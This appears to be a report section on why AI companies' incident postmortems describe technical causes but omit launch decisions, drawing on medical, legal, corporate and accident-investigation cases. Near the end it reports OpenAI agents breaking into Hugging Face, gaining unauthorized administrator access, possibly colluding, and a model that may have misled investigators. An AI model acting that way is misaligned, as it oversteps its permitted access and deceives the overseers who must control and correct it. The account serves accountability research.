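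The legal argument still holds in a weaker form. OpenAI had to assume that the states would eventually see the June 27 alert, so it lost relatively little by publishing it first and could choose the context. The technical report uses the safer "could have", and OpenAI put off its review of people's decisions. A lawyer protecting privilege might well recommend separating the two, but so might an engineer who had five weeks to write a technical report, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

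OpenAI's candor also attracted more questions. On September 9, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) used the company's disclosures and outside audits to argue for mandatory oversight. He asked Altman whether OpenAI had rejected any recommendations from its Safety and Security Committee, and to provide any that it had.

### What happened when hospitals owned up

Doctors have long faced a similar choice. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), by Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues, measured what happened when the University of Michigan's health system became more open. Beginning in 2001, it investigated possible errors, told patients what it found, and offered compensation when it concluded its care had been at fault. When it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself.

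The researchers compared claims before and after the program, using records from 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 | 36% lower |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 | 65% lower |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | 30% lower |

The rate of total liability costs also fell by about 59%. Admitting errors did not lead to a surge in lawsuits at this hospital. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later years, so the program may explain only part of the drop. The hospital also employed its doctors and insured itself, which made it easier to settle quickly.

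McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found a less encouraging result in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). Most US states have passed apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. The researchers obtained eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered about 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty, and used differences between states to estimate the laws' effect. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery, but they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for the others. An early version of the paper put the increase in lawsuits at 46%.

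The researchers' explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to an error they hadn't suspected. Even if the patient can't use the apology as evidence, they now know to look for other evidence. Surgical errors may be more obvious, so an apology would tell the patient less.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Michigan's patients got an investigation, an explanation and, where the hospital was at fault, compensation. Apology laws give patients none of these, and most protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. The study of apology laws also had no data on how often doctors apologized.

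A typical AI postmortem is more like the bare apology. It goes to everyone, including people who hadn't connected their troubles with the product, and it usually doesn't offer compensation. So the medical evidence gives some support to lawyers who advise silence, but only for companies that don't intend to pay the people they harmed.

### Customers, recruits and investors

Customers can't inspect a model or watch the company test it, so they judge the next release partly by how the company explains the last failure. A bug is gone once engineers have fixed it, and a detailed explanation shows customers and potential recruits that the company has good engineers. But if managers ignored a warning, the same managers will probably decide on the next release, so admitting the mistake casts doubt on their later decisions too. A company therefore has a commercial reason to explain the bug at length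 and write little about the managers.

Companies explain bad results differently from good ones. In *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), Bettman and Weitz coded the explanations in shareholder letters from 181 annual reports of the 1970s. Companies attributed unfavorable results more often than favorable ones to causes that were external, temporary and beyond their control. This could be self-serving, but managers may also believe it, because they expect their plans to work and look for outside causes when they don't. The data gave some support to both interpretations.

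Blaming something else for bad news may not help a company. In an experiment in *Mea Culpa* (Lee, Peterson and Tiedens, 2004), people had a better impression of a fictional company when it attributed bad news to internal causes it could control. The paper also examined the annual reports of 14 real companies over 21 years, and found that companies that accepted blame in this way tended to have higher share prices a year later. One possible reason is that a company that blames itself appears to be in control and able to fix the problem.

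Fourteen companies is a small sample, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Managers who know that a problem is nearly solved risk less by taking the blame for it, and the share price would rise whether or not they did.

A more basic problem with applying this research to AI postmortems is that it doesn't compare a technical mistake with an ignored warning. The study suggests that companies do better to say "our mistake" than "bad luck", but a faulty configuration is also internal and controllable, so a company can say "our mistake" about that too. Anthropic, for example, accepted blame for its three infrastructure bugs without describing who had approved the releases.

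An experiment about individuals comes closer to that comparison. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and colleagues showed people a video of a job interview with an accountant who had got into trouble over a former client's tax return. Some viewers heard that the accountant had filed the return incorrectly out of ignorance of the tax code, and others heard that the accountant had done so deliberately. An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty.

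When companies describe their launch gates, they fairly readily admit failures of competence, such as a missing test. They are less forthcoming about choices that might look selfish, such as exempting a change from testing to save time. Anthropic, for instance, left its own computing capacity out of its account of the Claude Code faults. Fear of a negligence suit is an unlikely reason for that omission, since nobody had been injured, but customers who suspected Anthropic of rationing capacity would have cared a great deal. OpenAI admitted launching despite its testers' doubts, but it presented this as misjudging the evidence, which is a failure of competence.

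It is harder to show that admitting a flawed launch process drives customers away. Brooks's lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly audience at 500 million people around the time of the sycophancy postmortem, and Lines's lawyers put it at 800 million by October 2025. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the admission, but any damage was too small to show up in these figures. Businesses that build products on a model may be less forgiving than people who chat with it, because they have to persuade their own customers that it is reliable.

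A planned stock market listing would give an AI company more reason to stay silent about a flawed launch decision, but it would also increase the legal risk of a misleading account. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, an admission that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $10 billion. Under the Securities Act of 1933, however, investors can sue a company over an important misstatement or misleading omission in its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares, without proving that it meant to deceive them.

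Outside such filings, the law is more lenient toward silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. If the furniture shop described the dropped filter and said nothing more, that would probably count as silence. If it told investors that the filter was the only cause while it knew about the agents' warning, that could be a half-truth. A company that plans to go public therefore has reason to avoid words like "alone" and "only", and perhaps to write nothing about its decisions.

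### Describing a superior's decision

The people who know most about a failure usually work for the people who approved the release. An employee who writes the postmortem may have to explain that a superior heard a warning and approved the launch anyway. That superior may read the draft and will have a say in the author's next promotion. So the author softens the passage or leaves it out, even without pressure from lawyers or the marketing department.

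Blameless writing only partly solves this. If the furniture shop has one head of product, "the head of product had sole authority over the release" identifies that person to everyone who works there. Fewer people hold senior roles, so decisions made at higher levels are harder to describe without identifying who made them.

Employees sometimes keep quiet to protect their careers. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled feeling unable, at least once, to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation, for instance as a troublemaker. The sample was small and came from ordinary businesses, but the finding probably applies to AI companies too.

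The most frequently cited case involving OpenAI is its dismissal of three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the organization OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had managed a safety program and had no reported role in the investigation.

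The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI had dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

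On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. They were more concerned about the effect on their former colleagues, who they thought had become afraid to speak. They argued that nobody at the company could tell what was allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal.

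OpenAI rejected this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied backing away from its safety commitments.

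Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI hasn't published its findings, perhaps to protect the employees' privacy or its own legal position. The three have an obvious interest in their version being believed, and only Korbak says the company gave him a reason connected with the investigation.

The real reason they lost their jobs may matter less to the career argument than what the remaining employees believe. Whoever writes OpenAI's next postmortem will know that two people who helped investigate the last big incident lost their jobs within weeks after its postmortem was published, and that one of them blames his contact with an outside investigator. A cautious person might leave out a sentence or two because of that, even if OpenAI's account is true.

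But the dismissals can't explain what the August documents left out, because they came later. The letter is even evidence against career reasons for silence in the earlier period. It says that until the week its writers were dismissed, OpenAI's employees could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". The writers may remember the old culture too fondly, but they had little reason to flatter the company that had just fired them.

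Other evidence from before October is mixed. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. But those agreements restricted what employees could tell outsiders, not what the company could approve for a postmortem. Georgetown Law also records that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, told users on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback. Her criticism was mild, and a junior employee might not have risked making it.

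### Reasons to be candid anyway

A company may still be better off admitting a process cause if the truth is likely to come out. Suppose admitting the agents' warning would cost the furniture shop $100,000 in settlements, while staying silent would cost it $150,000 if a plaintiff discovered the warning, because a jury would suspect a cover-up. Silence is then cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. For a well-known AI company, the chance may often be higher. Dozens of current and former OpenAI employees have talked to reporters, and by August 2026 several states were asking for the company's records.

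The experiment with the accountant supports this reasoning. When evidence of guilt emerged later, people had more trust in those who had apologized than in those who had denied guilt. A denial was better only if the later evidence showed innocence.

Candor has other advantages that are harder to measure. Engineers at the same company learn from a full account, and customers have more reason to believe a company's technical explanations if it has also admitted something embarrassing. Willison, for example, was delighted by OpenAI's second post on sycophancy. A company that compensates the people it harmed may also get some of the benefits Michigan saw.

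Of the three arguments, the legal one has the best evidence. The law protects fixes better than admissions, plaintiffs quote postmortems, and lawyers have cut down internal reports on data breaches. The legal argument explains particularly well why no company names the person who made the decision. It fits the Claude Code faults less well than the commercial argument does, because nobody was hurt. The career argument is plausible, but its most prominent evidence comes too late to explain most of the postmortems.

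Even the legal argument doesn't predict very well when companies will be candid. OpenAI's sycophancy postmortem scored 3 for process in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued. Its two documents from August 2026, when a subpoena was pending, scored 1 and 2, as the argument would predict. But a month later, with the legal threat no smaller, OpenAI explained fairly openly which assumption in its safety case had failed when another model reached the internet.

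## Whether the imbalance could be innocent

Fear of lawsuits, lost customers or an angry superior could each lead someone to leave a company's decisions out of its postmortem. These explanations all assume that the omission was deliberate, but some innocent explanations are also quite good.

### Failures that really are technical

The simplest innocent explanation is that the company had no flawed decision to admit. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. One cause it describes is worn-out GPUs, which can process requests wrongly and produce gibberish. If a GPU starts to fail and engineers replace it within the hour, a postmortem can be complete even if it describes only the hardware failure. About a fifth of the serious incidents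 ended without anyone making a fix, for example because the software retried a failed request until it worked.

The remedy test partly checks this explanation. In most of the postmortems graded so far, the company promised a new rule or review that passes the test, so the explanation probably applies to only a minority of the thin process accounts.

A process cause can also be real but very hard to see in a single incident. At Microsoft, people such as customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automatic monitors reported the rest. In the company's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The generative AI services had a much smaller variety of monitors, and nearly half were still in development or preview. Somebody presumably decided to offer these services before their monitoring was mature, but an engineer writing about one broken deployment could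 honestly miss that.

This excuse gets weaker each time a failure recurs. When OpenAI promised careful rollouts of configuration changes for the third or fourth time, it could have compared its earlier reports.

### A decision cannot be rerun

Engineers can often confirm a technical cause by experiment. They undo a change and the fault stops, or restore it on a test machine and the fault comes back. A company can't test a launch decision this way, because it can't release the same product to the same people twice, once after one week of testing and once after two.

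It is hard to say what the second week would have achieved. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot occasionally gives one customer another customer's address. Testers hold 2,000 conversations with it in a week and see nothing wrong. They don't know how rare the fault is, so suppose they started by treating three possible rates as equally likely.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 2,000 conversations | Probability of this rate before testing | Probability after a clean week |
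|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 86% | 33% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 33% | 51% |

The testers had a 36% chance of seeing the fault in the first week, which is the average of the three chances. A week without seeing it is evidence that the fault is rare, so the chance of seeing it in a second week falls to 15%. For the extra week to prevent the failure, a tester would also have to notice that the address belongs to someone else, and the head of product would have to delay the launch because of one odd answer. If each of those has a 50% chance, the extra week prevents the failure less than 4% of the time.

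These numbers are invented, and the extra week would be more likely to catch a more common fault. But the example shows how a failure can look careless afterward even though more testing would probably have missed it. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the shop would expect five such leaks in its first 50,000 customer conversations.

More testing of the same kind may not help. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) examines outages at 32 popular internet services and reports that upgrades often passed their tests and then failed in the full system. In one case, a new feature exposed a memory bug that appeared only under heavy use.

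A flaw in the launch process counts as a cause only if it made a difference to the outcome. Even a careful company may not know whether it did, so the company can honestly decline to write that it would have caught the fault with another week before launch.

But a company can report what it did without knowing what would have happened otherwise. It could write, "We had planned three weeks of testing and did one, because the spring sale was about to start," which would be true whatever the other two weeks would have found. Companies also publish technical explanations they aren't sure of. OpenAI called its account of the sycophantic update's training an early assessment, and Anthropic withdrew its faulty sampling code from a model in which it couldn't reproduce the bug. Uncertainty therefore doesn't seem like a good reason to leave process causes out of postmortems that include uncertain technical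 ones.

Companies can sometimes rerun part of the process too, as Anthropic did with its automated code reviewer, but this works only for checks done by a program, not for those done in a meeting.

### Knowing how it turned out

People who know how a decision turned out are poor judges of what the decider could have foreseen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In one experiment, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the background. Four other groups were each told that a different one of these outcomes had happened. All the groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

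The students who had heard about an outcome rated it more likely than the students who hadn't did, even when the report was false. They also changed their minds about which background facts mattered. PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary for patient safety workers, uses the paper's term for this, "creeping determinism".

Knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important, which is especially relevant to postmortems. After the furniture shop's false refunds, the support agents' remark that the chatbot seemed generous looks like the most important sentence written that week. On March 3, it may have been one of thirty comments, alongside complaints about the chatbot's spelling and frequent apologies.

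FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the original experiments, lists two failures, one of them from 2025, and one success, from 2021, with 890 participants. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in medical diagnosis, legal rulings and financial forecasts, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on those experiments alone. The size of the effect in judgments about software launches is unknown.

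Outcome bias is a related mistake in judging how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked students to rate decisions about medicine and gambling. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision in one version where the man survives and another where he dies.

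The physician's decision is equally good in both versions, and it looks sensible. If the extra years apply to patients who survive the operation, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with it and 10 without it. But across five studies, the students rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. They did so even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had.

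The first of these studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Readers will probably judge a frankly described launch decision more harshly than it deserves, and a company that expects this may leave the decision out. That is understandable but not quite innocent, because the company is withholding facts to keep readers from drawing conclusions it dislikes. A more innocent explanation would be that the writers distrust their own hindsight and so avoid calling the decision a mistake.

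*Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff's later note on this research, distinguishes the bias from what people can genuinely learn by knowing what happened. His work drew on Roberta Wohlstetter's book about Pearl Harbor, where critics blamed the naval commander for missing warnings that had arrived among a lot of irrelevant information.

The security alert that OpenAI received on June 27, 2026, before its models broke into Hugging Face, raises the same problem. Its staff's advice to let the test continue was reasonable if 199 of the 200 similar alerts they had seen that month had meant nothing, but not if they had seen only three and all were real. Chen and colleagues found that only 11% of the generative AI incidents reported by monitors at Microsoft were false alarms. A similar rate at OpenAI would make dismissing an alert hard to defend. But those monitors mostly looked for slow or failing services,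 not break-ins, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure.

Hindsight bias is therefore a good reason not to write "that was a mistake" (a process grade of 2), but a poor reason to omit what the deciders knew and why they went ahead (a 3). Without that information, readers can judge the decision only by its outcome. The information won't eliminate their outcome bias, as Baron and Hershey's students showed, but it lets them check whether the decision made sense.

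### Does blameless writing exclude decisions?

A company that follows blameless practice may think it shouldn't discuss who decided what. Google's guidance, as quoted in *Blameless Post Mortems*, seems to support this, because it says a blameless account assumes that everyone "did the right thing with the information they had". Taken literally, this prevents a company from calling its launch decision wrong, which is the content of a 2. But the last five words also give the writer a reason to explain what information people had, which is the content of a 3.

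Google's internal postmortems include process causes. *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of them from 2010 to 2017, gives "immature change deployment planning" as an example of a systemic root cause. New software triggered 37% of the outages and new configurations 31%, so about two-thirds began with a change Google had chosen to make. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a space research center, notes that published guidance, including Google's and NASA's, recommends recording the reasons for decisions and learning from organizational as well as technical factors.

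The worked examples are narrower than the rules. USENIX's *Postmortem Action Items* (2017), an article by Google engineers, gives log analysis, diagrams of a request's path and reviews of memory dumps as examples of how to investigate an incident. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, from Google's book, describes an imaginary 66-minute outage of a search engine for Shakespeare. After a new sonnet is discovered, users search for a word that appears in none of the other works, and each failed search leaks server resources until the system collapses. The postmortem lists the heavy load and the leak as the root causes. An engineer who learns from examples like these will naturally look for causes in the logs and may never think to ask who approved the release.

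Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whose work has influenced blameless practice, would probably object to stopping there. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, quotes him as saying that a root cause is "simply the place where you stop looking any further". Dekker's books treat human error as the start of an investigation, much like the second stories that Kitchen Soap describes, and that approach applies to a head of product's decision as well as an engineer's. On this view, a blameless account that omits the launch decision is incomplete.

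Nash also summarizes a public account that does what Dekker recommends. In 2019 GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered that a security certificate had expired and that it had lost the key needed to renew it. Its servers stayed connected only because they hadn't needed to reconnect. Any interruption would have made them reject new connections across the whole system. GitLab fixed the problem before customers lost service, and wrote that when it created the key a year earlier, the team was very small and three of its members were still settling in. GitLab accused nobody, but it disclosed the kind of pressure that an account must disclose to earn a process grade of 4.

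The difference may be that GitLab was describing a near miss. Nash quotes Fred Hebert, an engineer at Honeycomb, who says near misses are usually more worth studying because they come without the pressure of fallout and blame. If he is right, fear of blame does more than blameless rules to stop engineers from writing openly about decisions. Near misses rarely become public, though. ITOps Times reported that they made up less than 1% of the accounts in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of reports on software failures.

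Blameless practice explains well why companies omit names, and it partly explains why they avoid the word "mistake". It doesn't explain why companies omit how many testers objected, how long the tests lasted or whether there was a deadline, since they could disclose these facts without blaming anyone.

### What other incident reports contain

AI companies may simply be writing postmortems the way the rest of the software industry does. Several researchers have counted the causes given in large collections of incident records.

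| Study | Records | Written for | Most common causes | Category for release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 outages at 32 internet services, 2009–2015 | The public | Upgrades 16%, networks 15%, bugs 15% | None |
| Aldea | 301 reports from the VOID, 2022–2024 | The public | Code defects 28%, capacity 26% | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, 2020–2024 | Microsoft's engineers | Infrastructure 27%, configuration 25%, code bugs 22% | None |

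The percentages from Gunawi and colleagues cover only the outages with a known cause. For 355 of the 597 outages, or 59%, they found no cause in the news stories and postmortems they read. Aldea (2025) had a similar difficulty in a bachelor's thesis, *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*. Most of the VOID's reports from those years said little more than that a service had a problem and the company had fixed it, so Aldea excluded everything under 750 characters. An AI model then sorted the rest and put about a quarter of them under "other".

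None of the three studies had a category for a decision to release something, so these counts can't show whether the whole industry describes technical causes and omits decisions. The studies also put some process causes under other categories. Gunawi and colleagues, for example, describe a Google outage that lasted longer because the company hadn't trained its on-call staff for that kind of power failure. That is a process cause as this report uses the term, and Google had made it public, but the study discusses it under human error, which accounts for 4% of the causes.

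Databases of AI failures have the same limitation. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), one classification in the AI Incident Database, a large public archive, is designed for technical causes such as insufficient training data. Others sort incidents by the harm they did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that with more information, analysts could identify causes more precisely, such as whether the instructions a company chose to give the people who rate a model's answers had biased their ratings.

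THIS Institute describes a study that classified both individual errors and the background conditions behind them in 126 investigation reports from an English hospital trust. Applying a similar scheme to software postmortems could produce a better count.

The Microsoft study comes closest to showing that the imbalance is innocent. The engineers were writing for colleagues, so they had no customers to reassure. The researchers drew up their categories after reading a large share of the incidents, and they would probably have added one for release decisions if the engineers had often blamed them. However, they recorded only the most prominent cause of each incident, which may often have been a bug even when a decision contributed. Lawyers can also influence internal records, as they have after data breaches. Most of the incidents were slow services or failed deployments, in which a launch decision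 matters less than it does when a company releases a chatbot that flatters people.

Many software companies explain very little about their incidents, whether the cause was a decision or a technical fault. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, collected more than 3,000 reports from the three largest cloud providers and found that Amazon and Google gave no detailed root causes in theirs. Amazon's reports averaged 151 words. On the scales used here, many such notices would score 0 or 1 in both columns. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore unusual more for how thoroughly they explain their technology than for how little they say about their decisions.

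That comparison is a little unfair to the cloud providers because it compares their routine notices with the AI companies' most prominent postmortems. Companies choose which failures to explain at length. ITPro's *The top three most likely reasons for a cloud outage* says that cloud providers seem to give causes only for outages that affect many customers, and Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found that providers more commonly offered little or no commentary.

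This selection could produce an imbalance even if every published account were complete. Suppose a company has ten failures with technical causes and ten caused by bad decisions. It publishes accounts of eight technical failures, because the engineers are proud of the detective work, and of two bad decisions. Readers would then see four technical accounts for every one about a decision. That would explain why so many postmortems are about bugs, but not why a published account has a gap in it.

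Some gaps might exist because engineers write about what they know, and the engineer who found a compiler bug may not know who approved the release. But *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024), a study of published incident reports, describes these reports as careful work by experienced engineers and managers, and a manager usually knows who approved what or can find out.

Habit and ignorance are also poor explanations for why a company would mention a decision without giving a reason for it. OpenAI included the June 27 advice in its technical report, for example, so it knew about the advice and thought it mattered. OpenAI may have left out the explanation innocently, because it deferred the review of its own response, but that reason holds only until the review is finished.

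## What investigators outside the company find

One innocent explanation for why companies write little about decisions is that there was usually no flawed decision to describe. If so, investigators with no stake in the company should also find mostly technical causes.

In every postmortem graded so far, the company chose the author, decided what to cover and controlled the evidence. A company can give up one of these powers and keep the others. Suppose the furniture shop hires an outside consultant to find out why its chatbot quoted an old refund policy, and hands over the search logs. The consultant finds the dropped filter and reports it honestly. But the report still gets a 0 for process, even though it is independent, because nobody asked the consultant about the launch and the support agents' warning isn't in the search logs.

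### NASA and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. NASA activated the Columbia Accident Investigation Board the same day, under a plan it had made after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had written the board's charter, and after members of Congress objected that the agency was more or less investigating itself, it revised the charter to give the board more independence. The board grew to 13 members with a large staff, read more than 30,000 documents, and held more than 200 formal interviews under a promise of confidentiality.

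The technical cause was a piece of insulating foam that hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Hot gas entered through the damage when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. To test this, the investigators fired foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

The board wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". One organizational cause was schedule pressure. NASA was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters had distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board also found that foam had damaged part of another shuttle's booster in October 2002, and that managers had let further flights go ahead before the analysis of that event was due.

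During Columbia's flight, engineers worried about the foam tried three times to get pictures of the wing. Managers didn't pursue the requests, and the board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that it was safe. The board printed an email that one engineer wrote but never sent, strongly objecting to the lack of pictures.

Because nobody can rerun a decision, the board also asked NASA what it could have done if managers had understood the damage early in the flight. NASA's engineers concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, which was already being prepared for its next launch, would have been risky but feasible. We can't know whether the crew would have survived, but this conclusion makes the refusal to get pictures a plausible cause of the deaths and not just a lapse.

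The report earns a 4 on both scales.

### Uber's test car

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. It has legal authority to investigate without an invitation and to issue subpoenas, and it decides what to publish. Companies supply documents and technical knowledge, but the agency's staff write the analysis. The NTSB can't punish anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which weakens one of the legal reasons for companies to stay silent.

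The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded her earlier path each time, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

In its 2019 report on the Uber crash, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. The agency also looked beyond human error and found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly, and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no dedicated safety manager, and it rarely checked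 the recordings that would have shown whether operators were watching the road.

The technical account gets a 4. The process account gets a 3 because it explains several of Uber's choices but gives less detail about who made them and under what pressure. Even so, a reader would be unlikely to conclude from it that the crash was only a software fault or only one person's inattention.

### Cruise hires a law firm

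Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is a useful comparison because it commissioned the investigation itself. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, saying, among other things, that the company had misrepresented information about its cars' safety.

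Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had responded to the collision, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers could not compel anyone outside the company to cooperate, but Cruise gave them access to its records and staff. They reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the car and found that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and then made the car pull over.

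The lawyers criticized Cruise more harshly than any AI company has criticized itself in a postmortem. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the public. According to their report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Cruise's representatives tried to show the officials a video, but connection problems interrupted it, and the representatives didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact.

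The report scores a 4 for process and a 3 for technical detail, but it is mostly about what Cruise did after the crash, with much less on whether Cruise had put its cars on the road too soon. The company also had unusual reasons to be frank. It needed its permits back. Its chief executive had also resigned and it had dismissed nine other leaders, so the new management was publishing criticism of people who had mostly left.

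The lawyers Cruise chose concluded that the evidence didn't establish that its leaders or employees had meant to deceive regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission doesn't strictly contradict the lawyers' conclusion, since the prosecutors' case concerned one written report that left out the dragging. But the prosecutors, who had legal powers of their own, obtained an admission that Cruise's lawyers had not.

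### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to an outside investigation of an AI company came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. The researchers' report had 91 pages and OpenAI's had 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

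They had planned to spend two days there, from July 29 to 31. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and another two in the middle of the month. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't get a much fuller set until the third visit, which brought the total to about 1,300.

The late data changed the researchers' account. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that their understanding "shifted greatly" during the last visit. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the same independent researchers would have given the public a less accurate account.

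The three researchers also had more material than they could read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 12 days to read a single transcript of two million tokens, and the researchers had 18 working days between them. So they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly even for its own researchers.

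These limits seriously restricted what the researchers could learn about the models, but the limits on scope mattered more for questions about management. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13.

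| What people at OpenAI did | Within the dates? | Within the seven questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Saw unauthorized messages in late May, but the warning didn't reach the leaders of the July response | No | No |
| Advised on June 27 that a test need not stop | Yes | No |
| Approved the restart on July 7 | Yes | No |
| Took until July 20 to connect the incident with their own tests | Mostly not | No |

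OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal service then, and the end date because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened. Those dates make sense for a study of what the models did, but a study of what the staff did would have run from the first warning to the detection, about eight weeks instead of two and a half.

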